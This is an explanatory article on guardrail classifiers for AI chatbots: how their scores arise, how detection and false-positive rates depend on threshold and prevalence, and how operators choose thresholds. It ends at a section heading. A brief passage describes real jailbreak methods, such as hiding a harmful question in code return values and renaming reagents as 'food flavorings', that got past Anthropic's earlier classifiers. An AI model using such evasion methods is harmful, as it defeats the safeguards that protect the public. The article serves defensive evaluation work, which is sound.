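# Setting and re-testing guardrail thresholds: detection, false positives and overfitting to the test corpus

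## What a guardrail classifier is and how its errors are counted

A guardrail classifier is a model that scores the text going into or coming out of an AI system for harmfulness. It may be a separate model or a small attachment to the main one. The operator sets a threshold, and the software flags every item that scores above it. Companies add these classifiers because training alone does not make a chatbot refuse every harmful request. Users find jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past that training, and a guardrail is a second defense that the attacker must also get past. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), counts a jailbreak as successful only when the guardrail lets the exchange through and the main model produces harmful content.

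Any realistic threshold lets some harmful items through and flags some harmless ones. Lowering it reduces misses but increases false alarms, so anyone judging a threshold has to count both. Error percentages mislead easily, because the same number of mistakes can be a small or large percentage depending on the total it is divided by.

### Where the classifier sits

A prompt classifier reads the user's message before the main model answers. A response classifier reads the answer, either once it is complete or while the model is still writing it. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Meta's early open guard model, treated classifying prompts and classifying responses as separate tasks, on the grounds that users mostly ask for information and the AI mostly supplies it. The same model did both, with the wording of its instructions changed for each task.

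A classifier that reads only the prompt or only the response can miss attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on an earlier Anthropic system that used one classifier of each kind. Some attackers scattered a harmful question across the return values of functions in code, so that the prompt looked like programming. Others told the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the response looked like cooking. The researchers responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with its prompt. Red-teamers, people recruited to attack the system, found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The second rate is roughly half the first, but 2 is a small number and the two systems guarded different versions of Claude.

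A "prompt" can also include text the user didn't type or even see, and that text can trigger a flag. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and web search results.

### What happens to a flagged item

The usual outcome is a refusal, in which the system discards the answer and shows a stock apology. Some operators also use human review, which OpenAI (2025) describes combining with automated systems to identify and block harmful material. A system can also have a middle category for doubtful cases. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for Bangla-language chatbots, refuses a prompt when its unsafe score reaches 0.43, sends it to review when no class gets a probability above 0.55, and allows the rest.

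Anthropic has recently used a milder outcome. When a biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the system re-routes it to Opus 5, which has less biological capability (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In other systems, a flag only sends the item to a slower, more accurate classifier. The outcome affects how much a false positive matters, since a wrongly flagged student who gets a slightly worse answer loses much less than one who gets none.

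### How a score arises

Many guard models are language models. At each step a language model gives every candidate token (a word or piece of a word) a raw number called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Developers train the guard to begin its answer with "safe" or "unsafe" and take the score from the probabilities of those two tokens. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, give the usual formula, where z stands for a token's logit:

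$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{\exp(z_{\text{unsafe}})}{\exp(z_{\text{unsafe}}) + \exp(z_{\text{safe}})}$$

With a logit of 2 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe", the score is 0.73. A threshold of 0.5 flags that item, while a threshold of 0.8 lets it pass. IBM's *Granite Guardian* (2024) instead answers "Yes" or "No" and adds up the probabilities of different spellings of each word. If a guard returns only a text label, with no usable probability, the operator can't set a threshold. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) points out this limitation in some existing models.

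The other common source of a score is a linear probe. While the main model processes text, it computes activations, long lists of numbers at each of its layers for every token. A probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results with a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here ψ is the list of activations at token t, w the weights, b the constant and σ the squeezing function. Probes are attractive because they add little computation, since the main model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each takes about 377,000 operations per token, against about 8 billion for a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters.

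A probe yields a score for every token, but the operator needs one verdict per item. The method the developer uses to combine the token scores strongly affects the error rates. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, compared several methods on requests for help with cyberattacks. A plain average missed 99.13% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts, because one harmful passage hardly changes the mean of a huge document. Taking the peak of a running average instead cut the misses to 1.73%, but raised the share of harmless long prompts flagged from 0.5% to 13.55%. Developers of guards that score a response as it streams face a similar choice. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) flags a response after one very high token score or two fairly high ones in a row, and does not withdraw the flag afterwards.

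The score ranks items, and the threshold determines which ones are classified as harmful. Neither formula guarantees that an item with a score of 0.73 has a 73% chance of being harmful.

### Counting the errors

In a hypothetical test, a team runs its classifier with a threshold of 0.5 on 1,000 harmful prompts and 10,000 benign ones, all labelled by people.

| Invented example, threshold 0.5 | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
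|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Benign prompts | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. These two rates are the threshold's operating point. Each comes from a single row of the table, so neither changes if the team doubles the benign prompts with more of the same sort.

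Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. In the flagged column, that is 900 of 1,000, again 90%. Because this column mixes harmful and benign prompts, precision depends on how many of each the team happened to collect.

On a real service, the mix of harmful and benign messages is very different. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the service handles one million messages a day and 0.1% of them are harmful. This share is called the prevalence. At the same operating point, the classifier flags 900 of the day's 1,000 harmful messages and 9,990 of its 999,000 benign ones. Precision drops from 90% to 8.3%, meaning more than nine in ten flags are mistakes, solely because the mix has changed.

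### Why a flag rate is not a false-positive rate

Live messages arrive without labels. What the operator can count directly is the flag rate, the share of all traffic that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly. In the invented service it is 10,890 in a million, or 1.089%. Writing π for prevalence, D for the detection rate and F for the false-positive rate:

$$\text{flag rate} = \pi D + (1-\pi)F$$

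The term πD is the rate of correct flags, which a false-positive rate excludes. In the example, correct flags add only 0.09 percentage points, so the flag rate of 1.089% is close to the true false-positive rate of 1%.

The flag rate is close to the false-positive rate only when harmful traffic is rare and most flags are false. People often justify the substitution by citing only the first condition. If the invented service had a much better classifier that still detected 90% of harmful messages but flagged only 0.01% of benign ones, it would correctly flag 900 messages a day and wrongly flag about 100. The flag rate would be 0.1%, ten times the false-positive rate, even though harmful traffic would be just as rare as before.

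Anthropic has described the same figure as both a flag rate and a false-positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% for their final system on live traffic, and define it as "the proportion of queries refused". Anthropic's summary of the same work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries". This is probably not far wrong, and any error would make the system look worse than it is, because a classifier's false-positive rate cannot exceed its flag rate as long as it flags harmful messages more often than benign ones. But the figure doesn't show how many of the refusals were correct. An earlier system in the same paper refused fewer production queries (0.036%), and red-teamers found vulnerabilities in it at a higher rate. The final system's extra refusals could be blocked attacks or harmless queries refused by mistake,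 and someone would have to read them to find out.

### Three kinds of data

The calibration set is the labelled examples the team uses to choose the threshold. The test corpus is a separate set of labelled examples the team uses to score that threshold. Live traffic is whatever users send. Keeping the calibration set and the test corpus separate matters because a threshold chosen for its results on certain examples tends to look good on those examples.

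For most of their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that a classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They measured how well their probes stopped attacks using about 7,000 red-team exchanges, all from people whose exchanges had not been used in training. They tested the final system on live traffic in a month of shadow deployment, in which a classifier records its verdicts without acting on them. The WildChat calibration is looser than the definition above suggests, because it fixes how often the classifier flags a conversation but not how often it is right. The paper calls the 0.1% figure a refusal rate in one place and a flag rate in another.

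Kramár and colleagues separated their data sets more strictly than most. No prompt appears in more than one of their training, validation and test sets (they call the calibration set the validation set). The ordinary benign prompts used to choose the threshold were also unrelated to coding, while those used to test it were all about coding. Researchers call such a difference between the data available now and the data encountered later a distribution shift.

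Their results also show how much a false-positive rate depends on which benign prompts are counted. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to act as a classifier, flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts and 14.09% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. Both are valid false-positive rates for the same classifier. Likewise, the 1% in the invented table applies only to those 10,000 benign prompts and to traffic that resembles them.

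### Labels come from a policy

All of these counts assume that somebody has already sorted the items into harmful and benign according to a written policy, and policies differ. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 benign prompts in the invented corpus ask about testing a network for weaknesses, and that the classifier flagged 60 of them. If the company decides to prohibit such questions, the corpus then has 1,200 harmful prompts, of which the classifier flagged 960, and 9,800 benign ones, of which it flagged 40. The detection rate drops from 90% to 80% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.41%, even though the classifier's score for every prompt is unchanged.

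Ding and colleagues tested real guard models this way. They had people grade about 4,000 prompts and responses on a five-step severity scale, then drew the line between safe and unsafe at three points, which they called strict, moderate and loose. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate into one number. On prompts, Qwen3Guard's F1 fell by 19.2% between the strict line and the loose one, even though the researchers chose a new threshold for each. Part of that fall occurs because half of the items count as harmful under the strict line but only a quarter under the loose one, and precision falls as harmful items get scarcer. That change alone would lower the F1 of a classifier with 90% detection and 10% false positives from 0.90 to 0.82.

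Older classifiers infer the policy from labelled examples without ever seeing its text, so changing the policy means retraining them, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. Newer guards take the policy as part of their input. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to follow the policy in its input by deleting the violated category from an example's instructions and changing the example's label to "safe". *LPG* (2026) describes a test of whether models follow the policy they are given. The researchers took unsafe items and removed only the rule that each item broke, so that "safe" became the correct answer. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, switched its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was built for guardrail work, switched in 36%.

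Labels have limits even under a fixed policy. Those in *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of probes, describe only the request as written, not what the person intends or has permission to do, so a security researcher and a criminal who type the same sentence get the same label. Public test sets are also labelled under someone else's rules. *CourtGuard* (2026) lists items from well-known benchmarks whose labels conflict with the policy of MLCommons, an industry consortium, including a made-up corruption story about a US politician that was labelled "safe". The paper treats these as labelling errors. The annotators may instead have correctly applied a different policy, but a team that enforces the MLCommons policy would still be scoring its classifier against the wrong answers.

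In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote its biology safeguard rules for Fable 5 to exempt benign uses in detail, then retrained the classifier on new data made from those rules. In the company's tests, biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic presents this as a large cut in false positives, which is plausible because the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked. But the 85% is a drop in the overall flag rate, and it does not show how much came from the new rules and how much from the classifier applying them better.

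## What happens to detection and false positives when the threshold moves

Moving the threshold changes which items are flagged but doesn't change their scores. Lowering it can add flags but can't remove any, so the detection rate and the false-positive rate each rise or stay the same. The number of extra detections for each extra false positive depends on how the classifier's scores are distributed across harmful and benign items.

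### Two overlapping distributions

Real classifiers score some benign prompts higher than some harmful ones, so any threshold will miss some harmful prompts, flag some benign ones, or both. This table sorts the invented test corpus of 1,000 harmful and 10,000 benign prompts by score.

| Invented example: score | Harmful prompts | Benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 | 40 | 9,500 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 60 | 400 |
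| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 80 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 18 |
| Above 0.9 | 600 | 2 |

Most benign prompts score low and most harmful ones score high, but the scores overlap. A threshold of 0.5 flags the bottom three rows, which hold 900 harmful and 100 benign prompts. Lowering it to 0.3 also flags the row above, which holds 60 harmful and 400 benign prompts. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 flags 80 fewer benign prompts but misses 100 more harmful ones.

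On a finite corpus, the detection and false-positive rates move in steps, changing only when the threshold passes a test item's score. They therefore have to be counted at the exact threshold in use. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guardrails based on text similarity, describes published code that instead interpolated linearly between neighboring thresholds. For one simple classifier, this gave a false-positive rate of 50% at a threshold of 0.5, while counting the flags gave 23 of 1,500 benign items, or 1.5%.

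### Four thresholds on a million messages

On the invented service, with its 1,000 harmful and 999,000 benign messages a day, a threshold of 0.7 (80% detection and 0.2% false positives) produces these figures:

$$\text{correct flags} = 1{,}000 \times 0.80 = 800$$

$$\text{false flags} = 999{,}000 \times 0.002 = 1{,}998$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{800}{800 + 1{,}998} = 28.6\%$$

The same sums for all four thresholds give this table.

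| Invented example: threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Correct flags per day | False flags per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96% | 5% | 960 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 0.2% | 800 | 1,998 | 28.6% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 0.02% | 600 | 200 | 75.0% |

Each step down in threshold adds more false flags per extra harmful message caught than the last. Going from 0.9 to 0.7 catches 200 more harmful messages and adds about 1,800 false flags, or nine per extra catch. That ratio rises to about 80 between 0.7 and 0.5, and to 666 between 0.5 and 0.3. Whether the extra catches justify the false flags depends on the harm in question and on what a flag does to the user.

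Precision also depends on prevalence, which the operator does not control. With π again for prevalence, D for detection and F for false positives, the ratio of correct to false flags is:

$$\frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{false flags}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{D}{F}$$

At a threshold of 0.7, D/F is 400, meaning a harmful message is 400 times as likely to be flagged as a benign one. The service has 999 benign messages for every harmful one, so false flags outnumber correct ones by about 2.5 to 1. Precision at this threshold would be 80% if prevalence rose to 1%, and under 4% if it fell to 0.01%.

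### The ROC curve and the precision-recall curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the classifier flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. Random scores produce a diagonal line, while a good classifier's curve rises steeply near the left edge. The table's four rows are points on one such curve. Three of them lie in the leftmost hundredth of the plot, so a logarithmic horizontal axis is more useful for guardrails.

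The precision-recall curve plots precision against the detection rate, again for every threshold. Here random scores produce a flat line at the prevalence. *Limitations of ROC on Imbalanced Data* (2020), which examines scores for predicting death after a heart pump is implanted, puts that line at 8%, the share of patients who died within 90 days. The line would be at 9.1% for the invented test corpus and 0.1% for the invented service.

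*The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) explains that the ratio of positive to negative cases changes the precision-recall curve but, apart from sampling noise, not the ROC curve. Precision on the invented corpus is 66%, 90%, 98% and 99.7% at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Precision on live traffic is much lower, as the table shows. A precision-recall curve drawn from a test corpus is therefore a poor guide to precision on a live service unless the ratio of positive to negative cases is the same in both.

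One remedy would be to build a corpus with the same share of harmful prompts as real traffic, but at 0.1% prevalence a team would need a million labelled prompts to include 1,000 harmful ones. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends the cheaper approach of collecting enough examples of each class to measure the detection and false-positive rates well, then calculating precision for any prevalence of interest.

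*Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) favors precision-recall curves where flags go to people with limited time to process them, because a ROC curve alone does not show what share of flags will be right. This applies to a team of human reviewers. But neither curve determines which threshold to use, and neither does the area under it, as *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) points out.

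### From messages to conversations

A user who sends 20 messages gives the classifier 20 chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags each benign message with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in n messages is:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At 0.2% per message and 20 messages, that is 1 − 0.998²⁰, or 3.9% of conversations. In the same invented example, the figure is 64% at a threshold of 0.3, 18% at 0.5 and 0.4% at 0.9. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety in long conversations, uses the same expression for the chance that a chatbot gives at least one unsafe reply. It also uses the union bound, under which the chance of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. For 20 messages at 0.2% each, that limit is 4%, whether or not the errors are independent.

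False flags in a conversation aren't independent of one another. A false flag usually has a cause, such as a topic or a technical term, and the cause tends to persist. A classifier that re-reads the whole conversation at every turn will also process the passage that caused the flag each time. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, for example, the question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger a switch to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. An immunologist reported the same switch after using standard cancer terminology, according to *Claude Fable 5*, an article on the Italian technology site ilsoftware.it.

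Anthropic had said that fewer than 5% of sessions would trigger a switch. That average across all users could hold even if nearly all of an immunologist's sessions were flagged, so the complaints that ilsoftware.it presents as evidence against the figure may not contradict it.

In an extreme version of the invented example, 1% of conversations are about biology and all the false flags fall there. The false-flag rate there must then be 20% per message to keep the overall average at 0.2%, and 98.8% of those conversations will contain at least one false flag. Only about 1% of all conversations are affected, rather than 3.9%, but biology students can hardly use the service.

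Repetition also helps attackers. At 80% detection, someone who tries ten independent variants of a harmful request has an 89% chance of getting at least one past the classifier. Variants of one attack usually resemble each other, so the real chance could be much lower.

Published false-positive rates use different units, and a figure for conversations can't be compared directly with one for messages:

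- **Conversations.** Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude Fable 5 assess each conversation after responding. At a 1% false-positive rate it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, which may itself be wrong. For conversations of 20 messages, 1% would correspond to only 0.05% per message if errors were independent.
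- **Sessions.** *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports tests on about 1,000 harmless multi-turn chats. One detector, with thresholds set to catch 90% of attacks, flagged 11.6% or 20.0% of the chats, depending on which version of the attack data had set the threshold.
- **Answers checked sentence by sentence.** Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, introduced ResponseGuard, which checks an answer again after each new sentence. At a threshold of 0.5 it stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, and interrupted 28.5% of benign ones. In a ten-sentence answer, independent errors of just 3.3% per sentence would be enough to produce that second figure.

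### What a single summary number hides

Accuracy, the share of all items classified correctly, is the easiest of the common summary measures to dismiss. On the invented service, a guard that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate, while the classifier at a threshold of 0.7 is only 99.8% accurate even though it catches 800 harmful messages a day.

The F1 score ignores benign items that pass correctly, so it avoids that problem. But it changes with the mix of harmful and benign items, so the threshold with the highest F1 can differ between datasets. On the invented corpus, F1 is 0.90 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.75 at 0.9. On live traffic, it is 0.15 at 0.5 and 0.67 at 0.9.

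The area under the ROC curve does not depend on the mix. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But it averages detection over all false-positive rates, including ones that no operator would accept. Joining the invented points with straight lines gives an area of 0.976. A second classifier that detects nothing at false-positive rates below 1% and matches the first one from there on would have an area of 0.968. The areas are almost equal, but the second classifier is useless to an operator who can tolerate a false-positive rate of only 0.2%.

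*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that read a language model's internal signals, on four models and twelve families of jailbreak. The detector with the highest average area under the ROC curve, 0.962, caught 17.4% of attacks on average across the families when its threshold was set for 1% false positives. A linear probe on the same model had a smaller area, 0.938, but caught 41.6%, the most of any internal detector at that setting. Choosing by area would have meant choosing the worse detector for a service that needs a low false-positive rate.

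Averages over attacks can also hide sharp jumps. In one case from Tehabsim and colleagues, detection of a single attack family rose from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, because the attack's scores were bunched just under the first threshold. The area under the ROC curve for this family was 0.942. If the attack and benign scores had followed bell curves of equal width, that area would have meant about 73% detection at the first threshold. The area measures how well the scores rank attacks above benign inputs overall, but detection at a given threshold depends on the shape of the distributions.

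The problem also occurs outside language models. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) describes an audit of systems that detect unusual events in surveillance video. Even when the training and test footage came from the same dataset, catching 90% of the unusual frames produced a median of 26,406 false alarms per hour of video, which contains 36,000 frames at ten frames per second.

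### Scores with nothing in the middle

Moving a threshold is useful only if scores vary near it. Na compared ResponseGuard with GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and found that 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one. Benign items that such a guard misjudges get practically the same score as harmful ones, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 removes hardly any false positives. When false positives were limited to 1%, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall, so a guard that normally detected 80% of harmful items would detect only about 8%.

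Na tested one reasoning guard while proposing a rival to it. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) had already found the same pattern more widely. One guard in that paper, a version of Meta's Llama-3-8B trained for safety classification, detected 76.9% of harmful items with a 15.3% false-positive rate when it reasoned first and used a threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to allow only 1% false positives cut detection to 13.8%. Without reasoning, the guard detected 40.0% at the same false-positive rate, although its overall accuracy was lower.

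To see why, the researchers interrupted the reasoning after each token and read the score. For one harmless input, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned toward the wrong answer. The average score over many false positives rose in the same way.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number does not solve this problem. At a 1% false positive rate, the open reasoning model QwQ-32B detected 30.6% of harmful items when Chegini and colleagues took the score from token probabilities with reasoning turned off, and 10.0% when they used its stated confidence. Models tend to repeat a few round numbers, which leaves few distinct thresholds to choose from.

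Reasoning sometimes helps. On one test of whether answers about Covid research matched their sources, it raised QwQ-32B's detection rate at 1% false positives from 26.6% to 70.6%. The model already made few false-positive errors on that material, so confident mistakes limited its detection less.

### A new threshold or a new classifier

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues built a toxicity classifier from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and tested it on 100 harmful and 100 benign items (*Beyond Red-Teaming*, 2026). At a threshold of 0.37, its recall was 0.85 and its accuracy 0.80. Lowering the threshold to 0.15, the lowest score of any harmful item in the test, raised recall to 1.00 and reduced accuracy to 0.585. The classifier then caught all 100 harmful items instead of 85, but wrongly flagged 83 benign ones instead of 25.

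Changing the threshold moves the GPT-2 classifier along a fixed curve of detection against false positives. The team also trained BERT, another small model, and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data. At thresholds that caught all 100 harmful items, BERT wrongly flagged 59 benign ones and Llama-3.1-8B flagged 3. Llama-3.1-8B has a better curve than the GPT-2 classifier. No threshold gets the GPT-2 classifier to 100% detection with 3 false positives on this test, because it scores more than 3 benign items above the lowest-scoring harmful one.

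Even the perfect recall applies only to those 100 items. Elsewhere in their data, Kezins and colleagues found harmful prompts that all three classifiers scored far below the lowered thresholds, some as low as 0.002.

Only a change in how the classifier ranks items can improve both error rates at once. Stretching or squeezing the scores leaves the ranking, and so the ROC curve, unchanged. Na applied a single rescaling to ResponseGuard that cut the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 4.3% to 1.5%, which made the scores easier to interpret but didn't change the curve. Retraining or a larger underlying model can change the ranking, and sometimes new instructions can too. When Chegini and colleagues prompted QwQ-32B, with reasoning on, to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain, its detection on one benchmark rose from 21.5% to 40.1% at the same 1% false-positive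 rate.

Comparing two systems on both detection and false positives can sometimes show whether the trade-off between them improved or only the threshold moved. The exchange classifier from Cunningham and colleagues roughly halved the rate of vulnerabilities and also cut refusals on live traffic from 0.073% to 0.038%. Raising the old threshold would have cut refusals only by letting more attacks through, so the improvement on both measures suggests a better trade-off, although the evidence on vulnerabilities is thin. Their final system had fewer vulnerabilities than the exchange classifier but more refusals, and lowering the exchange classifier's threshold might have had the same effect. The final system's clearer gain was in computation, which fell to 3.5% of what the original pair used.

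## Choosing the threshold

Many guardrails run at a threshold of 0.5 because that is the default. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, the F1 scores of two widely used guards, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, peaked at a threshold of around 0.1. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for the standard machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that 0.5 is probably the wrong choice for most tasks.

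An operator might want the highest F1, the lowest total cost of errors, a cap on false positives, or a guaranteed level of detection. On the invented service, these aims lead to thresholds ranging from 0.3 to 0.9.

### Minimizing expected cost

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the principle: give each item the label with the lowest expected cost. For a guardrail, the operator has to put a cost on a missed harmful message and another on a false flag. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost per message is:

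$$\pi(1-D)\,C_{\text{miss}} + (1-\pi)F\,C_{\text{false}}$$

Lowering the threshold slightly raises detection by ΔD and false positives by ΔF. This saves πΔD × C_miss and adds (1−π)ΔF × C_false, so it pays as long as:

$$\frac{\Delta D}{\Delta F} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve, which flattens as the threshold falls. The best threshold is where the slope has dropped to the value on the right. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, gives an equivalent condition for medical tests.

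In daily counts, the condition means that lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as each extra catch adds fewer false flags than the number that would be as bad as one miss. The table applies this condition to two values of that number, with one false flag as the unit of harm.

| Invented example: threshold | Misses per day | False flags per day | Total cost if a miss costs 50 | Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 |
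|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40 | 49,950 | 51,950 | **89,950** |
| 0.5 | 100 | 9,990 | 14,990 | 109,990 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 1,998 | **11,998** | 201,998 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 200 | 20,200 | 400,200 |

At a ratio of 50 the best threshold is 0.7, and at 1,000 it is 0.3. The operator needs only a rough ratio, because 0.7 is best for any value between about 9 and 80, and 0.5 for any value between 80 and 666. For rare harms, knowing only that a miss is worse than a false flag doesn't rule out any of the four thresholds, so Smits is too optimistic in arguing that it is enough to know which error matters more.

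The consequences of guardrail errors are hard to estimate. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of a guardrail for one local language setting, reports from field experience that false positives annoy users and raise maintenance costs, effects that a count of refusals would miss.

If p is the probability that an item is harmful, flagging it has the lower expected loss whenever p × C_miss exceeds (1−p) × C_false. When C_miss is 50 times C_false, that means flagging everything with a probability above 1/51, or about 2%. But setting the threshold to 0.02 would be a serious mistake on the invented service, because its scores are not probabilities. Messages that score between 0.5 and 0.7 include 100 harmful and 7,992 benign ones a day, so only 1.2% of them are harmful.

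Even models sold as giving true probabilities can be far off. Messoudi and Mansar (2026) tested several in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, and for one, Jev, the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency was 3.4 percentage points on one moderation dataset and 18.3 on another. Naive methods of setting the threshold exceeded the intended risk in roughly half of the settings tested, compared with 7.8% for a method with a built-in statistical margin.

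### Fixing a false-positive budget

Operators who can't agree on costs can often agree on how many false positives they will tolerate. In the Neyman-Pearson approach, they set a maximum false-positive rate and choose the threshold that detects the most harmful messages without exceeding it. With a limit of 0.2%, the invented service would choose a threshold of 0.7 and detect 80% of harmful messages. With a limit of 1%, it would choose 0.5 and detect 90%.

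The procedure needs only benign examples. Liang and Li (2026) use it in *Steer-to-Detect* for a detector of AI-written text. They score a set of human-written texts and choose the lowest threshold that no more than the permitted share of them exceeds. They prioritize limiting false positives because a wrong flag can mean accusing an honest student of cheating. The method also suits guardrails because harmless prompts are easy to collect, while a collection of attacks goes out of date as attackers change their methods.

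A rate measured on a finite set can be lower than the true rate by chance. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) therefore describes how to choose a stricter threshold that keeps the true rate under the limit with high probability.

A false-positive budget does not limit misses. The reasoning guard that detected only 13.8% of harmful items at a 1% false-positive rate was within its budget. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) illustrates the same problem with data on criminal reoffending, where the standard method held one error rate to a 25% target and left the other uncontrolled. The paper proposes letting the classifier decline to decide on some items and capping both error rates among the rest. A guardrail would have to send the undecided items elsewhere, such as to a human reviewer or a second classifier.

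### Fixing a detection floor

The opposite rule is to fix a minimum detection rate and accept the false positives that come with it. Of the invented service's four thresholds, only 0.3 detects at least 95% of attacks, and it produces 49,950 false flags a day. This rule makes sense when a single successful attack could be catastrophic and a false flag does limited damage. Anthropic made this kind of trade-off when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

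A floor of 100% is fragile because one mislabelled or very odd prompt can lower the threshold for all traffic. Kezins and colleagues call the threshold that caught all 100 of their harmful items "pessimistic". A floor of 95% or 99% depends less on any single item, but any floor holds only for attacks that resemble the ones in the calibration set.

Messoudi and Mansar limit a different quantity, the share of allowed items that are harmful. This works in their safety and moderation datasets, where between 44% and 67% of items are harmful. On the invented service, a guard that allowed everything would easily meet a 5% limit, because only 0.1% of the allowed items would be harmful. For rare harms, the floor should apply to the detection rate.

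### Maximizing the Youden index or F1

The Youden index is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. On the invented corpus it is 0.91 at a threshold of 0.3 and 0.89 at 0.5, so maximizing the index means choosing 0.3. The index looks neutral because it doesn't include prevalence or how much harm each kind of error does. Kezins and colleagues used it to set their ordinary thresholds. Because their test had equal numbers of harmful and benign items, maximizing the index was the same as maximizing accuracy.

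Smits shows that the rule does contain a cost ratio. D − F is highest where the slope of the ROC curve is 1. Putting 1 on the left of the cost condition gives:

$$\frac{C_{\text{miss}}}{C_{\text{false}}} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

At a prevalence of 0.1%, the index weights one miss the same as 999 false flags. At 1%, it weights one miss the same as 99, even though a miss does the same harm. Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist who cares less about missing lung cancer in men than in women because men get it more often.

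He does defend the index for some uses. When a disease is rare and a positive result only sends the patient to a doctor, it is reasonable to weight misses very heavily. A guardrail whose flags only trigger a second check is in a similar position.

F1 does depend on prevalence, but a team that maximizes it on a test corpus uses the corpus's prevalence: on the invented corpus it favors a threshold of 0.5, on live traffic 0.9. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) writes F1 as a function of prevalence, which in the notation used here is:

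$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi D}{\pi + \pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

Maximizing F1 also implies a cost ratio. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that when scores are true probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum achievable F1. The invented service's best F1 on live traffic is 0.67, so this rule would flag items with a probability of harm above about 33%. That cutoff is right if a miss costs only twice as much as a false flag. On the same traffic, the Youden index implies that a miss costs 999 times as much. An operator who picks either index for convenience makes a strong assumption about costs without discussing it.

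Lipton and colleagues also found that for a classifier with no information at all, the way to maximize F1 is to flag everything.

### FlexGuard: a written rubric or a small labelled set

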